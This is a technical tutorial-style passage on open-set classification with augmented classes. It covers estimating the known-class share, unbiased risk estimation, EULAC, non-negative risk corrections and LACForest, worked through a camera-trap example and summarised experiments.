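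4. Refit the α_k and β_k by logistic regression with K + 1 classes. Each test object counts partly towards every class, according to its probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.

No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Liu and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points. The exponential form is essential because without it, the same loop applied to the camera could settle on any θ from 0 to 0.6, depending on where it started.

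The model also gives confidence intervals, which the usual estimators of this kind lack. To test a candidate share, one holds the share at that value, refits everything else and measures how far the log-likelihood drops from its maximum. The 95% interval contains every candidate for which twice the drop is at most 3.84.

In simulations, the three known classes and one new class were all normally distributed in six dimensions. There were 1,200 labelled and 1,200 test objects, and the new share was 0.4. The typical (root mean square) error in the estimated new share was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for PULSE (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022), a method that needs nearly pure regions. The intervals contained the true new share in 94% to 95% of 1,000 repetitions. The simulated data followed the model exactly, so these figures show performance under ideal conditions.

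Liu and colleagues also tested the density-ratio method on 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, treating the most expensive range as new. The new share was again 0.4. The method estimated 0.414, with an interval from 0.387 to 0.442, and PULSE was just as close at 0.388. Each of the three known classes made up 0.2 of the test data. The density-ratio estimates of these shares were all within 0.012 of the truth, but PULSE's were 0.112, 0.133 and 0.368. Classification accuracy was 0.945 for the density-ratio method and 0.789 for PULSE. Price ranges are ordered, which probably suits a model in which the classes differ steadily along the features.

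Sang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model*, tested the exponential model on data that did not fit its form. They simulated a single known class with a true θ of 0.4 and fitted the model with φ(x) = x. The estimate of θ was about 5 points too low when the log of the density ratio was quadratic, and about 9 points too high when it followed a more irregular curve. Increasing the total sample from 1,500 to 7,500 left both biases almost unchanged, so the confidence interval would have narrowed around the wrong value. The classification error was 0.19 to 0.22, compared with a best possible error of 0.07 to 0.08.

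Their alternative replaces β·x with a sum of flexible curves, one for each feature. This still determines θ if at least two of the curves are not flat, but it fails with only one feature. It reduced the bias to less than one point at the largest sample size and matched the simpler model when that model was correct. With 1,500 examples, however, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 73% and 61% of the time in the two curved settings. It also leaves out interactions between features, such as a size that is typical of a fox only at night.

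For records of a Swiss tree species, the flexible model estimated that the tree was present at 12.4% of the unlabelled locations (interval 10.6% to 14.2%), and the simpler model estimated 14.6%. The true figure is unknown, but the difference between the estimates is a reason to fit both models.

### What a wrong estimate does

A classifier that uses an estimate of θ treats that multiple of P_kc as known objects and the remainder as new ones. In each cell it picks the label with the largest share. For the camera, where the true θ is 0.6, the results are:

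| Estimate of θ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | new | new | new | new | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | fox | new | deer | new | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | fox | new | deer | new | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | fox | fox | deer | new | 0.22 |

Any estimate of the known animals' share of the test data between 0.30 and 0.93 gives the best possible rule. An estimate of 0.9 leaves 0.10 of the test data in cell 2 for badgers, slightly more than the 0.09 each for foxes and deer. At 1.0 the badgers' apparent share falls to 0.08, less than that of foxes or deer, so the classifier no longer labels cell 2 as badger. It still classifies cell 4 as new, because no known animal occurs there. At 0.2 it classifies every fox and deer as a badger.

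Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry on MNIST, with half of the ten digits as known classes. They varied the true θ from 0.1 to 0.9 and trained their classifier with estimates over the same range. Wrong estimates reduced performance, but overestimates did much less harm than underestimates. The kernel estimator's values were close to the true θ. Shu and colleagues repeated the test on two other sets of handwritten digits and also found the kernel estimate accurate in most cases.

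This asymmetry is convenient because impure regions and poor classifiers push estimates upwards, but it depends on how common the known classes are. Rejecting every known object adds at most θ to the error, so a low estimate can do little damage when most test objects are new. The asymmetry also depends on counting all mistakes equally, since an estimate of 1.0 makes the camera miss 40% of the badgers. A biologist who wanted to know what proportion of the animals were badgers would get 10% instead of 40% from the estimate of 0.9, even though the classifier worked well.

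Deep networks can perform better when trained with a value of θ other than the true one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the true θ was 0.6. On CIFAR-10, training with that value gave an AUC of only 0.56 for detecting new classes, while training with 0.9 gave 0.85. On house numbers, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90. They therefore stopped estimating θ for deep networks and chose the value with the lowest training loss, which is a tuning setting and not an estimate of the share of known objects. The higher value probably worked better because of difficulties in training, since the true θ should be the best choice for a classifier that learned perfectly.

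### When the new class is rare or absent

Estimating a small new share is much harder than estimating a large one. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 test pictures, the ratio in cells 1 and 3 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. That is acceptable when badgers are 40% of the animals. When they are 1%, the standard error is still about 2.2 points, which is too large to distinguish a few badgers from none. Reducing it to 0.25 points would take about 80,000 pictures in each set. The sample size in Ramaswamy and colleagues' guarantee grows with 1/(1 − θ)², so it is 1,600 times larger when 1% of the objects are new than when 40% are.

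Another problem with the kernel method is that its estimate of θ can never exceed 0.9, because Ramaswamy and colleagues capped λ at 10 for convenience. Zhang and colleagues kept the cap. If badgers were 1% of the animals, the method would report at least 10%. The camera's classifier would still make the right choice in every cell, but the threshold method that limits missed new objects would raise an alarm for every picture, as it did when the operators overestimated the share of badgers.

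If best bin estimation returns a value close to 1, there may be no new objects, or the classifier may have failed to find them. With no new objects, labelled and unlabelled pictures look alike, so the estimate should be close to 1. An untrained classifier also produces an estimate close to 1. Garg and colleagues ran into this at the start of training, when the combined method would have discarded nearly all the unlabelled data, so they first trained the classifier for 100 passes without discarding anything.

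Liu and colleagues' model assumes that the share of new test data is above zero. If the share is zero, the test data contain no information about the new class's α and β, so every value fits equally well and the theory behind the confidence intervals no longer applies.

A rare class can still be easy to notice. If 1% of 1,000 test pictures showed badgers, about six of them would fall in cell 4, which contains no labelled animals. Looking at those six would confirm that a new class had appeared, long before any estimator could measure its share.

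## Estimating test error without any labelled example of the new class

With an estimate of θ, the camera's operators can estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use, even though nobody has labelled a badger. They use an unbiased risk estimator, a formula computed from the available data whose expected value equals the true test error. They can also train a classifier by searching for the one that minimizes this formula.

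### Deriving the formula

Zhang and colleagues derived the estimator for one family of loss functions, and Shu and colleagues later gave a more general version that is easier to follow. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the correct label is y. For plain classification error, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let E_known, E_new and E_test be averages over the known-class, new-class and test distributions.

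1. The risk is the average loss in use: R(f) = E_test[L(f(x), y)].
2. The class-shift condition splits this average into a known part and a new part: R(f) = θ·E_known[L(f(x), y)] + (1 − θ)·E_new[L(f(x), ac)]. Nobody can compute the second part directly, because there are no labelled new objects.
3. The label in the second part is always ac, so the loss there depends only on x. The subtraction identity therefore applies: (1 − θ)·E_new[L(f(x), ac)] = E_test[L(f(x), ac)] − θ·E_known[L(f(x), ac)].
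4. Substituting this into step 2 gives

R(f) = θ·E_known[L(f(x), y) − L(f(x), ac)] + E_test[L(f(x), ac)].

The last term treats every test object as new, so it needs only unlabelled data. This gives the wrong loss for objects from known classes, so the first term subtracts that loss and adds the loss for their true labels, which requires labelled data and θ.

For the plain error, the formula amounts to counting. Each unlabelled object scores 1 if the classifier gives it a known label and 0 if the answer is "new". Each labelled object scores −1 if the classifier gets it right, 0 if it confuses two known classes and +1 if it answers "new". The estimate is the unlabelled average plus θ times the labelled average. For the camera, with θ = 0.6:

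| Answers in cells 1 to 4 | Labelled: wrong | Labelled: not called new | Test: not called new | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox, new, deer, new | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.48 = 0.12 |
| fox, fox, deer, new | 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.6 × (0.1 − 1) + 0.76 = 0.22 |
| fox, fox, deer, deer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 × (0.1 − 1) + 1 = 0.46 |
| new, new, new, new | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 × (1 − 0) + 0 = 0.60 |

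All four estimates equal the true errors.

Computed from samples, the estimate is right on average but noisier than an ordinary test. For the best rule, 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled pictures give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled test pictures, including badgers, it would be about 1.0. The operators would need about 4.5 times as many pictures in each set to match that. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that the subtraction can also make the computed risk negative, which causes trouble when training flexible models such as deep networks.

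The same rewriting helps with other kinds of incomplete labels. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) extends it to training examples with several candidate labels each, only one of which is correct. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) applies it where every class has some labelled examples.

### EULAC: one classifier for each class

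The error rate is hard to minimize directly because most small changes to a classifier leave it unchanged, while others make it jump. Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss, which changes gradually as the classifier changes.

Zhang and colleagues' method, EULAC, trains one two-way classifier f_k for each known class and another, f_ac, for the new class. It answers with the class whose classifier gives the highest score. For an object with label y, the loss is

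ψ(f_y(x)) + Σ_{k≠y} ψ(−f_k(x)),

where ψ(z) is small when z is large and positive. A low loss therefore requires a high score for the correct class and low scores for all the others.

Putting this loss into the general formula simplifies it. The losses for labels y and ac differ only in the terms for f_y and f_ac, so the rest cancel, and the labelled part becomes

ψ(f_y) − ψ(−f_y) + ψ(−f_ac) − ψ(f_ac).

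(One line of the published proof averages the subtracted term over the new class instead of the known classes, which appears to be a misprint.)

The minus signs make training harder. If ψ is convex, then −ψ curves downward, and a search can get stuck in a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing a ψ that satisfies

ψ(z) − ψ(−z) = −z.

The labelled part then reduces to f_ac(x) − f_y(x), and the whole objective is

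θ·E_known[f_ac(x) − f_y(x)] + E_test[ψ(f_ac(x)) + Σ_{k=1}^{K} ψ(−f_k(x))].

The first part is linear in the scores and the second is convex, so the sum is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. The logistic loss log(1 + e^{−z}) and the square loss (1 − z)²/4 satisfy the condition, but the ordinary SVM's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), does not. Its value at z = 2 minus its value at z = −2 is 0 − 3 = −3 instead of −2.

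With the square loss, we can solve the camera example by hand. The best score for a class in any cell is 2q − 1, where q is the proportion of the cell's test animals that belong to the class. For fox and deer, q is θ times the share of all labelled data that belongs to the class and falls in that cell, divided by the cell's share of the test data. For "new", q is 1 minus the q values for fox and deer.

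| Score | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1 | −0.57 | −1 | −1 |
| Deer | −1 | −0.57 | 1 | −1 |
| New | −1 | 0.14 | −1 | 1 |

Choosing the highest score in each cell gives the best possible rule, including "new" in cell 2.

With real measurements there are no cells to count, so EULAC uses kernels, the similarity functions that also appear in the estimator of θ. It replaces the averages with sample averages and adds λ times the squared size of each function, which keeps the functions smooth. By the representer theorem, each best function is then a weighted sum of similarities to the labelled and unlabelled training examples. With 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, each classifier has 1,500 weights. No term in the objective involves two classifiers, so a computer can solve for each separately, and with the square loss it does this by solving linear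 equations. Zhang, Ma and Bai's *EULAC* provides Python code for the kernel version and a deep-network version.

### Consistency and error bounds

An unbiased estimate of the surrogate loss is useful only if a low surrogate loss leads to few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does when ψ satisfies the condition above, is convex, differentiable and bounded below, and gives a lower loss to z than to −z for every positive z. As the classifiers' surrogate loss approaches the lowest achievable value, their error approaches the lowest achievable error. For the square loss, they also proved that

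excess error ≤ √(2 × excess surrogate loss),

where each excess is measured from the lowest achievable value. This is a loose guarantee. Ensuring an error within one percentage point of the best requires a surrogate loss within 0.00005 of its minimum.

This theorem is needed because the equality between estimated and true risk concerns the surrogate loss, and some surrogates lead to bad classifiers even with unlimited data. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper had asked whether the theorem was necessary, given that equality.

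The double hinge loss, max(−z, max(0, (1 − z)/2)), for example, satisfies the convexity condition but has corners, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its best score for a class is −1 wherever the class makes up less than half of the objects. If badgers were 30% of the test animals and foxes and deer 35% each, badgers would be 46% of cell 2 and the other two 27% each. All three scores would be −1, so there would be no reason to prefer any label. The square loss would give −0.08 to "new" (badger) and −0.46 to fox and deer, so it would still choose correctly. The reviewer accepted that the theorem was needed.

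With finite samples, the trained classifier also depends on which examples happened to be drawn. For n labelled and m unlabelled examples, Shu and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the trained classifier's risk exceeds that of the best classifier in the same family by at most

C × (2θ/√n + 1/√m).

The constant C grows with the number of classes and with the flexibility of the family. Zhang and colleagues' bound for the kernel version shrinks at the same rate.

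More data of either kind lowers the bound. With θ = 0.6, 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the part in brackets is 0.085. Doubling the unlabelled data lowers it to 0.076, and doubling the labelled data instead lowers it to 0.070. With unlimited unlabelled data, it would still be 0.054. These numbers describe an upper limit, and the actual error may behave differently. The bound also covers only the error that comes from having limited data. If no classifier in the family comes close to the best rule, more examples will not help.

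### When θ or the class-shift condition is wrong

These theorems assume that θ is known. If the operators use an estimate θ̂ instead, the estimated risk is off by

(θ̂ − θ) × E_known[L(f(x), y) − L(f(x), ac)],

and more labelled or unlabelled examples do not reduce this error unless they also improve θ̂. For the best camera rule, the average on the right is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Overestimating θ by 0.1 therefore cuts the estimated error from 0.12 to 0.06. The closed-set rule's estimate falls from 0.46 to 0.37, while the estimate for always answering "new" rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Too high a value of θ thus makes rules that get most known objects right look better than they are. The best camera rule still has the lowest estimate, but the operators would expect half as many mistakes as they will actually get.

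At θ̂ = 0.9 the best rule's estimated error is −0.06. A clearly negative error estimate from a large sample is a sign that θ̂ is too high or that the class-shift condition fails. There is no such sign when θ̂ is too low, because lower values of θ also fit the data.

The class-shift condition can also fail unnoticed. Suppose a fifth of all foxes turn pale in winter and move from cell 1 to cell 4. With the true θ of 0.6, the best rule's estimated error falls to 0.06, because the formula counts those foxes as badgers. The rule wrongly rejects them, so its true error rises to 0.18.

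### Choosing settings by cross-validation

Most training methods have settings that a user must choose, such as λ and the kernel width. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, and measures the error on the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the user picks the settings with the lowest average error.

Choosing between rules using labelled data alone can select the worse one. On held-out labelled pictures, the camera's closed-set rule has an error of 0.10 and the best rule has an error of 0.20, because the best rule rejects cell 2. Cross-validation would therefore choose the closed-set rule. If the operators also hold back some of the unlabelled pictures and apply the formula, they estimate errors of 0.46 for the closed-set rule and 0.12 for the best rule, and choose correctly. They should still measure the final error on fresh data, because the lowest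 of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

The best test of this idea comes from positive-unlabelled learning, where there is only one known class. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms, choosing each one's settings once by estimating accuracy from labelled positives and unlabelled data, and once by using true labels. The estimate differs from the accuracy given by the formula above only by a constant, so both rank classifiers in the same order.

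On one task that divides CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups, cross-validating with the estimate instead of true labels lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points for 16 of the algorithms. The two-class counterpart of EULAC's estimator reached 80.2% with the estimate and 82.0% with true labels. The exception was Holistic-PU, which reached 50.2% with the estimate and 81.8% with true labels. Cross-validation with the formula therefore works well for most methods, but checking the results against a small set of true labels is a sensible precaution.

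Wang and colleagues also chose settings by how well a classifier's scores separate labelled from unlabelled data. This measure doesn't need θ, and it ranks detectors in the right order on average. But it ignores where the cutoff lies, and on the same task two algorithms tuned this way had an accuracy of exactly 50%.

They also found a common mistake in how researchers prepare the data. Many experiments draw one pool of objects, label some of the known ones and treat the rest as unlabelled. Removing the labelled objects leaves too few known objects in the unlabelled set. Suppose the camera's operators label a third of the foxes and deer in a batch of test pictures. Known animals then make up 50% of the remaining pictures instead of 60%. The best rule gives a known label to 0.40 of those pictures instead of 0.48, so the formula with θ = 0.6 gives an estimated error of 0.04 instead of 0.12.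 Putting the labelled objects back into the unlabelled set when computing the unlabelled average corrects this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this correction raised the accuracy of EULAC's two-class counterpart from 80.2% to 85.9%.

### The nine-dataset experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested EULAC on nine datasets, mostly of images or sensor readings. In each, they hid a random half of the classes and drew 500 labelled examples, 1,000 unlabelled examples and 1,000 test examples that were not used in training. They repeated this for ten choices of hidden classes and ten samples per choice. They ran EULAC with the square loss and the kernel estimate of θ, and chose the kernel width and λ by cross-validation. The table gives the average macro-F1, multiplied by 100. The best rival is the best of the six methods they compared with EULAC.

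| Dataset | Plain SVM | LACU-SVM | Best rival | EULAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usps (handwritten digits) | 75.4 | 69.2 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| segment | 71.8 | 40.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| satimage | 54.7 | 51.6 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| optdigits | 80.1 | 80.9 | 87.8 | 91.5 |
| pendigits | 72.8 | 70.7 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| SenseVeh | 48.1 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 77.3 |
| landset | 60.4 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 85.7 |
| mnist | 66.7 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
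| shuttle | 37.4 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 |

EULAC came first on eight datasets, all but pendigits, where the Extreme Value Machine did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. EULAC's score rose as Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled data, as the error bounds suggest, while LACU-SVM's did not.

The paper's table of AUC values is less reliable. It gives LACU-SVM an AUC worse than random guessing on all nine datasets, and only 0.14 on usps. Zhang and colleagues used the highest known-class score to measure newness for this method, but that score is high for objects that look known, so they probably measured newness in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give LACU-SVM an AUC of 0.86 on usps, much closer to EULAC's 0.97. The plain SVM has the same problem on eight datasets. After the correction, EULAC would still have a higher AUC than every rival on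 eight of the nine datasets, but by less.

Two reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper questioned its comparison of EULAC with rival methods. One pointed out that Zhang and colleagues chose EULAC's settings by cross-validation but used default values for most rivals. Tuning does not seem to explain the gap, because LACU-SVM and the isolation-forest method improved only slightly with tuning and still did worse than EULAC. The other reviewer wanted results on data from the rivals' papers. On the newsgroup posts that Da and colleagues used for LACU-SVM, EULAC won 44 of 100 comparisons with linear boundaries, tied 30 and lost 26. With curved boundaries it won all 100.

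Another group, Shu and colleagues, got more mixed results when they ran EULAC with linear models on six datasets. Its macro-F1 on usps was 0.853, close to the original result even though the original used kernels. But it scored lower than a plain one-versus-rest classifier on two datasets, Texture (0.540 against 0.709) and Normal (0.586 against 0.679). Its accuracy was higher on both, so it probably did very badly on some classes, which lowers macro-F1 sharply. Shu and colleagues' own method, which uses the general formula with a different loss and a penalty on negative risks, scored 0.927 on Texture. So an unbiased risk estimate is not enough for good results, and the loss and training procedure also matter.

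### Objections to the method and its assumptions

Two reviewers doubted that the estimator was new. One said it was very similar, if not identical, to the one in *Multi-Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2017), which trains a classifier from several labelled classes and an unlabelled mixture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. Their main contribution was to apply the technique to learning with augmented classes, add guarantees for that problem and allow for changes in the proportions of the known classes. The same reviewer asked why they restricted the loss to one classifier per class. They did so to keep the objective convex. Shu and colleagues' general formula removes the restriction but gives up convexity.

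Another reviewer objected that training on the test distribution makes the evaluation unfair. Testing EULAC on the same examples it trained on would be a serious flaw, but the test examples were different. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Zhang and colleagues' paper, suggested that the objection came from an unclear description of the unlabelled data and asked for a clearer one.

The same reviewer made a better point about changes after training. EULAC needs the share of new objects in the unlabelled data to match their share in later use. The guarantee on missed new objects still holds if that share changes, as long as the new objects look the same. Suppose the operators train EULAC when 40% of the animals are badgers, and badgers later fall to 10%, with foxes and deer at 45% each. The rule that rejects cells 2 and 4 still catches every badger, but its error is now 0.18, compared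 with 0.13 for a rule that rejects only cell 4. To correct this, the operators would have to collect new unlabelled pictures, estimate θ again and retrain the classifier. They could keep using the old labelled pictures as long as the class-shift condition still held.

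## Training linear models, deep networks and forests on the corrected error

A classifier can be trained by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the test error, but how well this works depends on the kind of classifier. A rigid classifier may be unable to express a good rule, and a flexible one may lower the estimate, even below zero, without lowering the true error.

### Linear models

A linear model scores each class by a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. Suppose the camera's operators train one on the cell number alone. With a single measurement, each class has the highest score on at most one unbroken stretch. The best rule for the camera is fox, new, deer, new, which needs two separate stretches for "new", so no linear model can produce it. The best linear rule answers "new" only in cell 4. Its error is 0.22 instead of 0.12, and collecting more data cannot reduce it.

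Linear models do better when there are more measurements. Shu and colleagues trained them on six small datasets, with half the classes hidden, 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their method had the highest accuracy on all six. It beat a linear version of EULAC by 0.4 percentage points on two datasets, 10 points on Normal and 20 on Texture.

Both methods minimize the same kind of estimate, so the gap probably comes mostly from the loss. EULAC trains each score to separate one class from everything else. A linear score can't do that for a class that lies in the middle of the others, as deer do in cell 3. Shu and colleagues' loss uses softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Normal has seven classes and two measurements, so some of its classes may well lie between others.

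### How the estimate falls below zero

The trouble with flexible models comes from the part of the estimate that stands in for the new class:

(average "new" loss on unlabelled data) − θ × (average "new" loss on labelled data).

The "new" loss is the loss an object would incur if its correct label were "new". With unlimited data, the average "new" loss on the unlabelled data minus θ times the average on the labelled data equals the new class's contribution to the risk, which cannot be negative. With limited data, the difference can be negative. For example, if a network's average "new" loss is 2 on the unlabelled pictures and 10 on the labelled ones, and θ = 0.6, the difference is 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.

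A network can reach such a value only by treating the labelled pictures differently from other pictures of the same animals. Foxes and deer make up 60% of the unlabelled pictures, so if their "new" loss were also 10, the unlabelled average would be at least 6. Since the average is 2, their "new" loss averages at most 3.3. The network has memorized the labelled pictures and is much more confident about them than about fresh ones.

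Ordinary training also rewards memorization, but only until the loss reaches zero, whereas here the estimate can keep falling without limit. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, a "new" loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005% for "new". Each tenfold cut in that probability on the labelled pictures lowers the estimate by about 1.4, even if the network learns nothing more about foxes, deer or badgers.

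Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem with a single known class in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained a small neural network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. For comparison, they trained the same network in the ordinary way on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits. The network had about 500 times as many parameters as this second training set had examples. The unbiased estimate kept falling on the training data and went negative. On test data, the network trained with it at first did better than the ordinarily trained one but ended up worse. With a linear model, the estimate never went negative.

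Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, saw the same pattern in a related problem, where the training data are two unlabelled mixtures with different proportions of two classes. They tried a linear model and three neural networks, each with two losses. The negative estimates and the worsening test error either appeared together or not at all. Weight decay and dropout, two standard defences against memorization, did not fix the problem. Lu and colleagues only conjecture that the negative estimates cause the worsening test error. Memorization could cause both, in which case stopping the estimate from going negative would not address the cause.

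### Clipping, absolute values and penalties

Kiryo and colleagues replace the difference with zero whenever it is negative. In the example, −4 becomes 0, and pushing the difference lower no longer reduces the estimated error. The clipped estimate is never smaller than the original, so it is too high on average. They proved that, for a fixed classifier, this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow if the true difference is above zero.

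That condition matters because a good classifier has a true value close to zero. For example, with the plain error and 1,000 pictures of each kind, sampling error will almost never produce a negative estimate for the camera rule that misses the badgers in cell 2, because its true value is 0.16. The best rule misses no badgers, so its true value is 0 and about half of all samples give a negative estimate. Clipping raises the best rule's estimated error by about 0.7 percentage points on average, so it mostly penalizes good classifiers.

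Networks train on small batches of data. In practice, when a batch's difference falls below a tolerance, Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm goes further than clipping and takes a step that raises the difference, to undo some of the memorization. Lu and colleagues build a similar correction into the objective. They argue that clipping discards the information in the examples that trigger it, and propose a family of corrections that includes the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4.

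Shu and colleagues keep the estimate unchanged but add a penalty, λ(−r)^t, when the difference r is negative. The user chooses λ and t. With t = 1 and λ = 1, the penalty cancels r, which is the same as clipping r at zero. With t = 1 and λ = 2, the sum is −r, the absolute value of r. With t = 2 and λ = 1, the sum is r + r², which is lowest at r = −0.5, so the penalty allows slightly negative values but discourages very negative ones. This seems sensible because sampling error alone makes r slightly negative for some good classifiers.

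The penalty does not always set a lower bound. With t = 1 and λ = 0.5, for example, r = −4 becomes −2 after the penalty, so training still favors lower values of r. But Shu and colleagues also use a bounded variant of cross-entropy, which limits how far the estimate can fall.

They compared the three remedies on images, with six of ten classes known:

| Dataset | Accuracy: clipping | Accuracy: absolute value | Accuracy: penalty | AUC: clipping | AUC: absolute value | AUC: penalty |
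|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.865 | 0.776 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.809 | 0.747 | 0.870 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.853 | 0.757 | 0.927 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | 0.734 | 0.695 | 0.865 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.981 |

The three versions differ widely in accuracy but barely in AUC. They rank new objects above known ones almost equally well, so the two less accurate versions must set the threshold between known and new in the wrong place.

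The macro-F1 scores suggest which kind of mistake is more common. On SVHN, the network trained with the absolute value has an accuracy of 0.695. If all its mistakes were new objects taken for known ones, spread evenly over the classes, its macro-F1 would be about 0.74. If they were all known objects rejected as new, it would be about 0.67. The measured value was 0.736, so the network must accept far too many new objects as known. This fits the way the correction works, because raising the difference means raising the "new" loss on unlabelled data, which makes the network less likely to classify anything as new. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) similarly argues that, with a single known class, the unbiased and clipped estimates penalize the unlabelled class too little.

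The comparison is biased towards the penalty, though, because Shu and colleagues tuned it over 30 combinations of t and λ, two of which are clipping and the absolute value. The penalty should therefore beat those two methods after tuning. The large margins are still good evidence that the exact form of the correction matters.

Clipping is still used in positive-unlabelled learning. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on it for problems where one class is much rarer than the other and some unlabelled examples of the known class are hard to tell from the rest.

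### EULAC as a deep network

Zhang and colleagues also built a deep version of EULAC, in which one network produces the scores for all the classes. Training a network is a non-convex problem whatever the loss, so they dropped the condition that made the kernel version convex and used the sigmoid loss, ψ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), which lies between 0 and 1.

Their consistency theorem does not cover the sigmoid loss. This gap matters because, like the double hinge loss, the sigmoid loss pushes every score down wherever no class makes up more than half of the objects. The effect should be small for clear pictures of digits but larger for classes that overlap.

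They clip each classifier's estimate separately:

θ × (labelled average of ψ(f_y) + ψ(−f_ac))
+ max{0, (unlabelled average of ψ(f_ac)) − θ × (labelled average of ψ(f_ac))}
+ Σ_k max{0, (unlabelled average of ψ(−f_k)) − θ × (labelled average of ψ(−f_k), counting only class k)}.

In the last line, examples of other classes count as zero in the labelled average. (The published formula reverses two signs in the first line and omits the restriction to class k. Both appear to be misprints, and the version here follows from the paper's derivation.) Clipping each classifier's difference separately catches problems that a single clip on the total would miss. If one classifier's difference is 0.5 and another's is −0.4, the total is 0.1, even though the second classifier is already memorizing.

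On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, deep EULAC detected new classes with an AUC of 0.852. The best rival, which trains an extra class on artificially generated images, had an AUC of 0.699. The two performed about equally on MNIST and SVHN. The rivals had no unlabelled data, and Zhang and colleagues copied the rivals' results from an earlier paper, so the large gain on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect different training conditions.

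They chose θ by the lowest training loss, which is a bigger problem because the loss itself depends on θ. A higher θ subtracts more, so a network that gets most known objects right will tend to show a lower loss even if it is no better. On all three datasets the loss fell steadily as θ rose, so the rule always picked 0.9, the highest value they tried. That happened to help on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on MNIST 0.9 gave the lowest AUC of the four values reported, though by half a point or less.

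In Shu and colleagues' image experiments, deep EULAC reached an accuracy of 0.952 on MNIST and 0.835 on SVHN. Their penalty method reached 0.960 and 0.873, but their network with a single clip reached only 0.865 and 0.734. EULAC also clips, so clipping alone can't explain the poor results in the table. The loss and the separate clips probably account for the difference.

### A forest that estimates the new share in every branch

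A decision tree sorts objects with a series of questions, such as "is the cell number at most 2?". Each question splits a group, or node, in two, and the final groups are the leaves. A common way to choose a question is to compare Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions in a node. It is 0 if all the objects belong to one class. A random forest averages many trees, each built using a random selection of the measurements at every split.

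Ordinary trees would fail on the camera data. Cell 4 has no labelled animals, so separating it from cell 3 would not change the impurity of the labelled data, and the tree would call both cells "deer". LACForest, the method of Xu and colleagues, adds the new class to the calculation. The estimated new share of a node is

max{0, 1 − θ × (fraction of labelled data in the node)/(fraction of unlabelled data in the node)}.

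This applies the subtraction identity to one node. In cell 2, the new-class share is 1 − 0.6 × 0.20/0.28 = 0.57. The remaining 0.43 is split among the known classes in proportion to their labelled examples.

| | All cells | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 1 |
| Fox | 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Deer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |
| Augmented Gini impurity | 0.66 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

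Xu and colleagues call the result the augmented Gini impurity. It estimates the lowest average squared error possible with a single prediction for the whole node. They proved that the estimation error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

The estimate is unreliable in small nodes. Xu and colleagues require each one to hold at least 1% of the labelled data and 1% of the unlabelled data, which in most of their experiments meant 5 labelled and 10 unlabelled examples. If half the test data are new and a node of that size is also half new, its estimated new share has a standard error of about 0.27. They therefore grow the forest in two stages:

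1. Grow 100 shallow trees with the augmented impurity, and stop when no split would leave enough examples on both sides.
2. Give each unlabelled object a newness score, which is the average new share of the leaves it falls into.
3. Label the highest-scoring objects "new", as many as the estimated new share calls for.
4. Add these pseudo-labelled objects to the labelled data and keep splitting the same trees with the ordinary Gini impurity, until every leaf is pure or cannot be split.

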